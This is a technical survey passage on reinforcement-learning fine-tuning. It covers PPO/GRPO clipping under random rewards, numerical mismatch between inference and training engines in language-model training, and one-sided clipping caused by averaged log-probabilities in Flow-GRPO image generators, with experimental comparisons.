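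LGPO's average benchmark scores were about the same as GRPO's in ordinary training with four updates per batch. Skipping the old probabilities also cut the time for one pass through the data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours. But the gate doesn't measure how far the policy has moved or limit changes to responses below the threshold. Training is also sensitive to the threshold. Looser thresholds led to early collapse, and tighter ones held the reward down before training became unstable.

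### Clipping when rewards are random

If rewards are random, the plain policy gradient is zero on average, so any consistent change must come from something else in the algorithm. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded each response by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

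The suggested cause was clipping. Each batch of 1,024 responses was used for eight optimizer steps, so the probability ratios had moved away from 1 by the later steps. Once a token's ratio rises above 1.2, the token keeps its gradient only when the coin-flip reward gives it a negative advantage, so the average update lowers its probability. Below 0.8, it keeps its gradient only when the advantage is positive, so the average update raises its probability.

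This affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would need an impossible probability of 1.02 to reach the upper limit, so it never receives the downward push. A token at 0.02 receives it above 0.024. Over many updates, the model's existing habits could become stronger. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, has a habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning without running it, which it did in 65% of answers before training and more than 90% afterward. Before training, 61% of answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without it.

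Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging the minibatch to include all 1,024 responses, and collecting only 128 responses at a time. The last two leave one update per batch, so every ratio is 1. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code over 650 steps. With other random seeds, deleting the clip gave widely varying results, including some large improvements. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a steady range, but they took an eighth as many optimizer steps. Less training could also explain the difference, so these runs are weak evidence that clipping caused the gain.

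The abstract of the original June 2025 version left the mechanism open, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. A theorem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) limits when clipping could have this effect. Because every batch starts with ratios of 1, for small enough steps the average clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the average plain update does. With coin-flip rewards, the plain update averages zero for every policy. A bias from clipping would therefore need larger steps or repeated updates that fit the noise in one batch, which the theorem doesn't cover.

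Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared several algorithms under random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with two that follow the true policy gradient more closely, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple problem with two equally good choices, GRPO favored whichever was more likely at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased toward choices the policy already makes more often, but the bias may not come from clipping, because GRPO also differs from the unbiased methods in its normalization.

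Chen, Li and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). They used the same model and training data, but their prompt asked for the final answer in a box. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, so clipping was not necessary for the gain, and some runs with clipping got worse.

They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the experiments because, with random rewards, the unclipped part changes sign at random and largely cancels over time, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the noise's accumulated effect after about 17², or 289, steps.

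Chen and colleagues found that entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected about one token in a thousand. A low clip fraction is therefore weak evidence that clipping has no effect. Clipping also prevented at least one failure. Without it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. The same model improved with clipping.

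Accuracy is a poor measure of clipping's effect in these experiments because Qwen2.5-Math is sensitive to its prompt. Shao and colleagues raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8% without training, by adding Latin placeholder text to the prompt. A change in answering style could therefore produce most of the reported gain.

The starting model matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 percentage points on one set of responses and 4.5 on another, compared with 2.9 and 0.6 for the earlier checkpoint. The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, but it shows that a large gain in one model and none in another is not enough to identify a fault in the algorithm.

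### The case for a single unclipped step

Taking one step per batch removes the main problem that trust regions address. The samples come from the same policy that the optimizer is updating, so the gradient has no error from stale data. The remaining risk is that the step is too long.

Clipping may be unnecessary when steps are small compared with the clip range. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in this case, clipping and ratio weighting do not change the main term in the policy's average movement. In simulations with exact averages, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, but every run ended at the same policy that the plain update would reach.

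Many practical runs also work without an active clip. The original GRPO run appears to have used one update per batch, and a plain policy gradient did well in the robot tasks described earlier. Shao and colleagues' runs with one update didn't collapse either, although they used half the learning rate of the Countdown runs.

The learning rate roughly limits how far AdamW moves each weight in one step, and a cap on the gradient's overall size can reduce the effect of an unusually bad batch. But neither limit adjusts for how much a weight change alters the model's probabilities. The same weight change may barely affect the model's responses early in training and change them substantially later.

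### What would identify the cause of the collapse

Testing whether the lack of clipping caused the collapse requires adding a different limit on updates or changing one of the other possible causes. Turning clipping on or off in the run with one update per batch would not help, because both versions would be identical.

| Possible cause | Change to the run with one update | Result that would support it |
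|---|---|---|
| Individual steps are too large | Measure KL divergence on the same batch after each step, and shorten steps that exceed a limit | Large steps come before the collapse, and the limit prevents it |
| Each step uses too many puzzles | Use batches of 64 puzzles instead of 128 | Training is stable without any new limit |
| Updates damage confident tokens | Add the likelihood gate and measure each step | The gate prevents the collapse although steps are as large as before |
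| Small steps add up to too much drift | Use a much stronger KL penalty toward the starting model | Steps are small throughout, and only the penalty prevents the collapse |
| The inference engine and trainer disagree | Make both compute identical probabilities | Training is stable with the same step sizes |

Each test needs several random seeds because results without clipping varied so much in the random-reward experiments. Measuring the step is the best first test, since it only requires calculating the batch's probabilities once more and doesn't change the training. If, until the collapse begins, the KL divergence per step stays as small as it was in the stable run with two updates, oversized steps are unlikely to be the cause.

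## Late 2025 onward: clipping measured from the wrong policy

When a trainer takes several updates per batch, the change that clipping limits is measured from the old policy in the ratio's denominator. In many language-model systems, a different policy generated the responses.

### Why two engines disagree about the same model

Generating text is slow because a model must finish each token before starting the next. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took about 70% of the time in one 32-billion-parameter training run. Developers therefore generate responses with a specialized inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both programs load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently.

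The order of arithmetic operations can change the result because computers round as they go. Many systems use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Engines usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

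Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, give two reasons why the order differs. The engines use different routines for the same operation, and a single routine may split up a sum differently when the batch size changes. An engine can therefore give the same text slightly different probabilities depending on what else it is processing. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that each subnetwork is either chosen or not, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones process a token.

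Most of the resulting gaps are tiny, but a few are large. Zhong and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's output "The problem states that there exist real numbers" and found that the engines assigned nearly the same probabilities to most of the tokens. But after "states", the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap was small, but the log-probabilities of the worst tokens differed by nearly 1, so their probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

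Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had reported a more extreme case in a blog post that August. With identical weights, the inference engine gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the trainer gave them 0. In their 2026 lecture, they reported that the largest gap between the two engines' probabilities was 1.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems. Generating with 8-bit integers raised the smaller model's largest gap to about 1.0. The largest gap also grew with response length and with differences in how the two engines split the model across processors.

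### What recomputing the old probabilities leaves out

The trainer needs old probabilities to calculate importance ratios. The inference engine can supply the ones it sampled from, but a common design recomputes them in the trainer at the start of each batch. This keeps rounding differences between the trainer and the inference engine from triggering the clip.

But any gap that existed before the batch began appears in both the numerator and denominator of the recomputed ratio, so it cancels. This removes staleness from the ratio along with the rounding differences. Asynchronous systems often produce stale samples because they keep generating text while the trainer updates the model, so a response may come from weights several updates old.

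Yingru Li argues in *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, that PPO is mathematically sound but many implementations mistakenly treat the recomputed policy as the one that generated the data.

### Splitting the error for one token

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes with one extra probability, computed by the trainer using the weights that the inference engine had when it sampled the token. Call these the sampler's weights. The log of the full ratio then splits exactly:

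log(current trainer / rollout) = policy lag + numerical discrepancy

policy lag = log(current trainer / trainer at the sampler's weights)

numerical discrepancy = log(trainer at the sampler's weights / rollout)

The split is exact because the extra term is added once and subtracted once. It separates the effect of changing the weights within one program (the policy lag) from the effect of running the same weights in two different programs (the numerical discrepancy).

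Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.40. The trainer computes a probability of 0.42 for that token with the sampler's weights, 0.60 with the weights at the start of the batch, and 0.63 after one update on the batch. The full ratio is 0.63 / 0.40, or 1.575. Policy lag contributes a factor of 0.63 / 0.42, or 1.50, and the numerical discrepancy between the engine and the trainer contributes a factor of 0.42 / 0.40, or 1.05. The natural logs of these factors, 0.405 and 0.049, add up to 0.454, the log of the full ratio.

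The token comes from a high-scoring response, so its advantage is positive, and the clip range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Policy in the denominator | Old probability | Ratio | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout policy | 0.40 | 1.575 | lost |
| Trainer at the sampler's weights | 0.42 | 1.50 | lost |
| Trainer at the start of the batch | 0.60 | 1.05 | kept |

The token is already 1.5 times as likely as when the engine sampled it, but its ratio is well inside the clipping range because the denominator is the batch-start policy. Training can keep raising the token's probability, and the next batch will again start from a ratio of 1.

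In Li and colleagues' measurements, the two parts of the error, numerical discrepancy and policy lag, behaved differently. When the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token, in natural-log units, throughout training. When it used old weights at normal precision, the numerical discrepancy was below 0.001, but the policy lag grew roughly a hundredfold.

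Both parts bias the gradient through what Li and colleagues call drift. As with the k1 loss on older samples, the average of s, the gradient of a token's log-probability, is no longer zero when another policy generated the text. Even if every possible next token were equally good, the update would move the model toward the rollout policy where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. GRPO's baseline doesn't prevent this, because it makes the advantages average zero for each prompt, not at each point in a response. After a mistake in a solution, for example, the expected advantage is negative.

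A constant discrepancy adds roughly the same bias to every step, but the bias from policy lag can compound because the trainer's own updates create the lag. A biased update increases the lag, which increases the bias of the next update.

### The Countdown test with a stale sampler

Li and colleagues measured how much each correction helps by training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, the number puzzle from the earlier one-update experiments. Each run lasted 40 steps, with 64 puzzles per step and eight responses per puzzle. The stale inference engine was set to receive new weights every 64 steps, so it kept the initial weights for the entire run.

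Each method's score is the KL divergence between its final model and a model trained on fresh samples with no deliberate mismatch, divided by the noise floor. The noise floor is the average divergence between two independently trained fresh-sample models. A score of 1 means that the mismatch changed the result no more than ordinary randomness would. The table gives averages over three runs at step 40. The starting model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles, and training on fresh samples raised this to 46.5%.

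| Method | Updates per batch | Deviation, stale weights | Accuracy, stale weights | Deviation, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipped from the batch start | 4 | 699 | 0.0% | 14.3 | 26.2% |
| The same without clipping | 4 | 534 | 0.0% | 336 | 0.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 345 | 0.2% | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| Importance weights capped at 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 20.9% | 0.74 | 43.2% |
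| Li and colleagues' correction | 1 | 1.9 | 31.7% | not run | not run |

A clip measured from the start of a batch can limit only the movement within that batch, and the 8-bit columns show that it did so. With up-to-date weights, clipping reduced the deviation of four-update training from 336 to 14.3, close to the result with a single update. With stale weights, most of the movement had happened before the batch began, and clipping gave no benefit.

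Both versions failed, ending with an accuracy of zero, so the difference between 699 and 534 is little evidence that clipping made matters worse. Averaging the runs another way gives 804 and 718.

The score of 1.9 comes from the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), which changes several things at once. It clips the ratio measured from the sampler's weights, subtracts the drift, and sends new weights to the inference engine when the effective sample size becomes too low. It also takes one update per batch instead of four. Clipping can still take effect with one update because DLC's ratio includes all the movement since the engine last received new weights.

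Li and colleagues did not run ordinary PPO with only its reference policy changed, so the test can't show how much of the improvement comes from that change. The closest controlled comparison is between the plain policy gradient and capped importance weights, which both take one update per batch. Weighting alone reduced the deviation from 345 to 4.5, so accounting for the lag matters, but this result comes from weighting rather than clipping. Experiments by Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin give some indirect support for changing the reference. PPO did learn from stale samples in their experiments, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy from which the ratio was measured.

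A trust-region safeguard can fail even with a good reference policy. On Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues tried M2PO, which measures ratios from the sampler's weights and drops tokens until the remaining ratios are close enough to 1. Its deviation reached 10,768 and its accuracy fell to zero. PPO with ratios clipped relative to the policy at the start of the batch reached a deviation of 1,100 and an accuracy of 20.7%, while DLC reached 3.1 and 49.6%. These are single runs, so the ranking could change with more of them. In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, two of three DLC runs also collapsed when the inference engine never received new weights.

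The experiments also used short responses, of at most 377 tokens, and plain gradient descent without momentum, whereas most language-model training uses AdamW. Sampling from the initial weights for 40 steps made the data staler than in many asynchronous systems. When the sampling weights were at most four versions old, a plain policy gradient still failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but capping the importance weights gave 52.9% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for fresh samples. That test did not include PPO with clipping measured from the policy at the start of the batch, so how much accuracy that method loses at mild staleness remains unknown.

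### Changing only the reference policy

Qi and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the reference policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Each batch contained 64 problems with eight responses each, and the trainer took four steps per batch. The inference engine had current weights at the start of every batch, so the recomputed policy and the rollout policy differed only by the numerical discrepancy.

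One method, MiniRL, clipped the ratio measured from the recomputed policy but weighted each gradient by the ratio measured from the rollout policy. Hilton and colleagues had also used separate policies for clipping and weighting, which worked on delayed video-game data. With MiniRL, the gap between the engines grew and performance collapsed.

MiniRL differs from the stable methods in other ways, so Qi and colleagues also modified one of the stable methods, their own DPPO, which drops tokens based on an estimated divergence instead of a ratio. DPPO remained stable when they measured that divergence from the rollout policy. When they measured it from the recomputed policy and changed nothing else, the gap grew and training collapsed. They saw the same pattern with a much looser rule that dropped a token from a low-scoring response only if its probability had fallen by at least 0.5.

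Such small average differences could decide whether a run survives, plausibly because updates can widen the gap between the engines and a limit measured entirely inside the trainer does nothing to stop this. Li and colleagues found that the discrepancy stays constant, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because they chose short runs to take measurements before any collapse. The discrepancy may be steady in a healthy run and grow in a failing one, in which case the growth could be partly a symptom of the failure.

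### A run with no numerical discrepancy

Zhong and colleagues built an inference engine, VeXact, that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. Replacing vLLM with VeXact removes the discrepancy without changing the algorithm.

The first experiment used a plain policy gradient with one update per batch, so clipping was not involved. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. This is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can cause a collapse, and it makes them a serious candidate explanation for collapses in other runs that take one update per batch.

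The next comparison used GRPO with four updates per batch on Qwen3-1.7B. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed old probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, recovered partly, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and the rollout policy in the denominator, the reward fell to about 0.4 but not to zero. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds, other training problems and a Llama model.

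When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the estimated KL divergence stayed nearly flat and close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Like the clip, the estimate used the recomputed probabilities, so it left out their difference from the rollout policy's probabilities. When the rollout policy was the reference instead, the KL estimates rose noticeably.

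Zhong and colleagues argue that the rollout policy failed as a reference in this experiment because the gradient still belongs to the trainer's version of the model, even though the ratio is correct. The inference engine's version generates the responses, so an update can improve the trainer's version without improving the inference engine's. In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

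### The rollout policy or the trainer at the sampler's weights

Qi and colleagues recommend measuring from the rollout policy. The theory behind trust regions concerns the policy that produced the data, and the inference engine has already computed that policy's probabilities. They estimate that not recomputing these probabilities reduces training costs by about 25%.

Yao and colleagues object that a clip measured from the rollout policy reacts to rounding. Suppose the inference engine gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.013 at the same weights. The ratio is 1.3 before any training, so a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient on the first step. In their tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, clipping from the rollout policy did not work consistently. Qi and colleagues' algorithm largely avoids this problem because a change of 0.003 barely affects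 a divergence. GRPO with ordinary clipping from the rollout policy collapsed in one of their larger experiments. Their evidence therefore supports using the rollout policy as the reference for a divergence limit more than for a ratio clip.

Li and colleagues prefer to compute the clipped ratio against the trainer run at the sampler's weights, with a separate term for the numerical discrepancy. Rounding can't trigger this clip, and the ratio still includes the whole policy lag. The drawback is the extra time needed to run the trainer again at old weights. In their 1.7-billion-parameter test, DLC took 113 seconds per step, compared with 53 for capped importance weights, although about 19 of the 113 seconds went to a redundant calculation that better code could remove.

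When the inference engine has current weights at the start of each batch, the trainer at the sampler's weights is the same as the recomputed batch-start policy. Qi and colleagues' experiments are therefore direct evidence against using that policy as the clipping reference. However, Zhong and colleagues nearly matched VeXact while keeping the recomputed ratio in the clip. They corrected for the discrepancy between the engines by applying capped importance weights and dropping whole responses on which the engines differed too much. This suggests that the recomputed reference can work with fresh weights if something else controls the discrepancy, but MiniRL shows that importance weights alone may not control it.

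For stale samples, the evidence against measuring the ratio from the batch start is much clearer, because that ratio leaves out the lag entirely. The setting that selects the reference is worth checking in the code, since a library may change it without raising an error. The documentation for swift, another training library, describes a filter for stale responses that uses the rollout probabilities if it has them and otherwise falls back to the stored old ones, so the same threshold can apply to a different distance.

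### Whether capped importance weights help

Yao and colleagues' remedy keeps the recomputed ratio in the clip and multiplies each token's term by

min( trainer at the start of the batch / rollout, cap )

In the worked example, this weight is 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying it by the batch-start ratio of 1.05 gives 1.575, the correct importance ratio. The default cap in verl is 2. If a token's probability is near 1 in the inference engine and near 0 in the trainer, the weight is close to zero and the token contributes almost nothing to the update.

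The weight corrects the estimate but doesn't limit how far the policy moves. The example token keeps its gradient, and its push toward a higher probability is now 50% larger.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, capped weights improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model. Training with capped weights on text generated with 8-bit integers also gave better results than training without them on text generated at normal precision. In tests with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, only capped weights worked consistently, while recomputing alone, clipping from the rollout policy, and using uncapped weights all had problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose engines already agreed closely, the weights neither helped nor hurt.

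Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Adding a cap of 3 to two methods made both collapse earlier. Their explanation is that rare tokens have the noisiest ratios, so the cap mostly reduces the weight of those tokens and biases the update against them.

Much of this disagreement comes from different comparisons. Yao and colleagues compared capped weights against using no correction, while Qi and colleagues compared them against uncapped weights. The two groups also capped different ratios. Yao and colleagues' ratio covers only the gap that existed when the batch began. Qi and colleagues' ratio also includes changes during the batch, so capping it can remove part of the signal from training itself. Qi and colleagues' results don't support removing caps altogether, because they kept a cap of 5 in their larger experiments, including those with their own algorithm.

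Findings still conflict on whether capping the weights helps keep training stable. Yao and colleagues report that uncapped weights can amplify noise until training crashes, but in Qi and colleagues' test, training lasted longer with uncapped weights than with capped ones. The two groups used different models, tasks and algorithms, and neither result explains the other.

Capped weights seem to handle a small, steady discrepancy better than a large lag. In Li and colleagues' Countdown runs with an 8-bit sampler, capped weights kept the model's deviation at the noise floor. When the sampler used stale parameters for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, capped weights worked for about ten steps, but by step 40 the deviation was 115 times the noise floor and accuracy had fallen from 33.4% to 0.5%. Token-by-token weights are incomplete even without a cap because, as Yu and colleagues point out, they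 don't correct the probability of the text before each token.

### Making the engines agree

Another option is to reduce the discrepancy at its source. Yao and colleagues first tried this by changing vLLM to report the probabilities it actually sampled from and to compute its final layer in 32-bit precision. These changes reduced the discrepancy but did not eliminate it.

Using FP16 instead of BF16 is a simpler change. Both formats take 16 bits, but FP16 keeps three more significant binary digits, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller for numbers of ordinary size. Its range is much narrower, however, and values above about 65,500 overflow. Zhong and colleagues cite two papers that found FP16 helpful for stability, including *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi and colleagues, 2025).

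Batch-invariant kernels are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. VeXact combines them with a shared model implementation to eliminate the discrepancy. The fixed order slows generation because the engine can't choose the fastest way to divide the work. For mixture-of-experts models, router replay records which subnetworks the inference engine chose for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. This removes the largest jumps but leaves the ordinary rounding differences.

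Qi and colleagues argue that such fixes often depend on a particular engine or model design, which limits where they can be used. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without router replay outperformed the baselines that used it. Adding replay to DPPO improved the results further, so better engines and better algorithms seem to complement each other.

When generation takes most of the training time, 8-bit sampling is an attractive way to speed it up, but using it means accepting a known discrepancy between the engines. Engine fixes also don't address policy lag, because an asynchronous system will still train on stale samples even if its two engines agree exactly.

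## October 2025 onward: clipping that acts on one side only in image models

Language models choose tokens from a finite list, but image generators produce continuous values, so their importance ratios follow a different formula. In 2025, researchers found runs in which clipping never acted on image samples that training was making more probable, but still acted on some that training was making less probable.

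### How an image generator becomes a policy

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of small denoising steps. Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are closely related. At each step, their network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should change, and the sampler moves a short distance that way. These models work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder converts to pixels at the end.

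A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. Policy-gradient methods need a choice with a probability, which this sampler does not provide. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the sampler's deterministic equation with a random one that produces the same distribution of noisy images at every step. Each denoising step then has the form

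next latent = μ + σ × z

where μ is a mean that depends on the network's velocity, σ is the noise level for that step, and z is a list of independent standard normal values. Every step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and it plays the part that a token plays in a language model. GRPO can then work as usual, giving every denoising step the advantage of the finished image it led to. The added randomness is only for training, and verl-omni's *Flow-GRPO* (2026) notes that the standard inference pipeline doesn't change.

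### The ratio of two Gaussian steps

After some optimizer steps, the network gives a different mean for the same noisy image. Let d be the current mean minus the old one. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a latent is minus its squared distance from the mean, divided by 2σ². A sample from the old policy lies at a distance |σz| from the old mean and |σz − d| from the current one, so

log r = (|σz|² − |σz − d|²) / 2σ² = z·d / σ − |d|² / 2σ²

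The last term, |d|² / 2σ², is the KL divergence between the two Gaussians, and it is the same in both directions. The term z·d / σ is random, with an average of zero and a variance of |d|² / σ². Therefore

mean of log r = −KL

variance of log r = 2 × KL

The log-ratio averages below zero whenever the policy has moved, but the ratio still averages exactly 1, like any importance weight. Slightly more than half of the ratios are below 1, and the rest exceed 1 by enough to keep the average at 1.

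The imbalance hardly matters for small updates. At a KL divergence of 0.02, the log-ratios have a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, 15.5% of the ratios fall below the range and 15.6% above it.

### An upper limit that never triggered

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) counted the ratios beyond each edge of Flow-GRPO's clip range at each denoising step. No ratio went above the upper edge at any step, while many fell below the lower edge, but only at the final step. A sample with a positive advantage loses its gradient only when its ratio is above the upper edge, so clipping never limited the push toward high-scoring images.

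In the same runs, the measured reward rose while the images got worse. Models rewarded for legible text filled more and more of the picture with text, until the scenery and variety were gone. Models rewarded by a predictor of human preferences drew almost the same face from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies. Models trained with DanceGRPO, a similar method, produced images with horizontal and vertical stripes.

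Wang and colleagues attribute the one-sided clipping to the −KL term, which they take to mean that the average ratio is below 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because a true ratio averages 1. They report that the ratios were typically within 0.001 of 1. If these were true ratios with a standard deviation of 0.001, the KL divergence would be about 0.0000005. The resulting shift would be about 2,000 times smaller than the spread, so clipping would act almost equally on both sides.

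### Averaging where the formula needs a sum

The code suggests a better explanation. DDPO is an earlier method that trains diffusion models with PPO. The version of its code that Hugging Face (2023) distributes computes a log-probability for each value in the latent and averages them, but the correct Gaussian log-probability is their sum. A 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 64 × 64 × 16, or 65,536, latent values, so averaging divides the log-ratio by 65,536, and the program clips the 65,536th root of the true ratio.

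Flow-GRPO probably averages log-probabilities too, because ratios this close to 1 with no clipping above the range are consistent with averaging but not with summing. Its clip range of 0.9999 to 1.0001 is also evidence of averaging, since it would be extremely tight for a true ratio. With averaging, that range allows the true log-ratio to reach 0.0001 × 65,536, or about 6.55, in either direction, so the true ratio can be anywhere from about 1/700 to 700.

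Such a wide range lets the policy change a lot before clipping has any effect. The shift in the log-ratio grows in proportion to the KL divergence, while the spread grows only with the square root of the divergence. By the time a noticeable share of samples reaches either edge, the shift is larger than the spread, and nearly all of those samples are at the lower edge.

Suppose a denoising step has a KL divergence of 10. After averaging, the log-ratios have a mean of −0.000153 and a standard deviation of 0.000068. About 78% of the ratios fall below the lower clipping bound, and about 0.01% fall above the upper one. The average ratio is below 1, at 0.99985. The table compares this with clipping true ratios at the usual range.

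| KL divergence of the step | True ratio below 0.8 | True ratio above 1.2 | Averaged version below 0.9999 | Averaged version above 1.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 20% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 5% | 31% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 78% | 0.01% |

True ratios also become lopsided after a large update, but by then the clip has long been acting on both sides. The averaged version never goes through this early, balanced stage. Its upper clipping edge lies (6.55 + KL) / √(2 × KL) standard deviations above the mean. This distance reaches its minimum of 3.6 when the KL divergence is 6.55, so at most about 0.015% of the ratios can exceed the upper edge, whatever the size of the update.

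These figures assume the update is unrelated to the noise in the samples. But training on a batch raises the ratios of its high-scoring samples, so more of them could cross the upper clipping bound than calculated.

Here, a KL divergence of 10 corresponds to shifting the mean of each latent value by less than 2% of the noise level. Across 65,536 values, these shifts together leave the two distributions barely overlapping, with a total variation of 0.97. A trust region based on the whole latent is therefore very strict, and the images might look much the same after a step that violates it.

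The noise level explains why Flow-GRPO's lower clipping appeared only at the end of denoising. The share of noise, t, falls from 1 to 0 as the image forms. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and steps of equal length, the KL divergence from a given change in velocity is proportional to (1 − t) / t. The same change therefore produces 81 times as much divergence at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so the last step reaches the lower edge of the clipping range while earlier steps are still far inside it.

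### Reading and setting the clip with averaged log-probabilities

Averaging also makes other statistics misleading. In the example with a KL divergence of 10, the true ESS fraction for that step is exp(−20), or about two in a billion. ESS computed from the averaged ratios would equal almost the whole batch, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change ESS, and the weights otherwise vary very little.

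The average ratio does show the problem. With 1,000 independent samples, an average of 0.99985 is about 70 standard errors below 1, but a log that prints three decimal places will show it as 1.000.

The simplest repair is to divide the clip range by the number of latent values. Dividing 0.2 by 65,536 gives a range of about 0.000003 on each side of 1. This roughly restores the behavior of a true ratio with a range of 0.8 to 1.2, including clipping on both sides for small updates. The ratios must be computed in a format precise enough to distinguish values this close to 1. The 32-bit format is adequate because its numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, but BF16 rounds any ratio within 0.001 of 1 to exactly 1. A Flow-GRPO run with only the clip range changed would directly test whether the missing upper limit causes the loss of image quality.

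### Ratio normalization

GRPO-Guard uses a more complicated correction:

normalized log-ratio = σ × (log r + KL) = z·d

Adding the KL divergence centers the log-ratio on zero. Multiplying by σ cancels the division by the noise level, so the spread depends only on how far the mean has moved. A single clip range can then act on both sides and at every denoising step.

The normalized ratio is no longer an importance ratio. Clipping now depends on the distance between the two means, whereas the KL divergence also depends on the noise. A shift of a given size changes the distribution much more at a low-noise step, but it has the same effect on the normalized ratio at every step.

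GRPO-Guard also divides the loss at each denoising step by the length of that step, which changes how much each step contributes to the update. Gradient sizes differed between steps by a factor of about 20 under Flow-GRPO and about 2.5 under GRPO-Guard.

Wang and colleagues tested the full method with three rewards. GenEval checks whether an image has the right objects, colors and positions, PickScore predicts human preference, and the third reward measures how accurately the model draws text. They also computed a "gold" score by averaging the scores of three other image-quality models, scaled so that the starting model scored 1. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The baseline was Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev.

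| Model and reward | Reward before training | Reward, baseline | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, baseline | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| SD3.5, text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1, text | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

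GRPO-Guard had a higher gold score in every comparison while reaching almost the same reward. It didn't stop over-optimization, since the SD3.5 model trained on GenEval still lost 11% of its gold score. The gold score also has limits as a measure, because in the PickScore runs it rose to 1.16 for the baseline even though that model's faces had become nearly identical. In a more direct check, people compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images, both for visual quality and overall.

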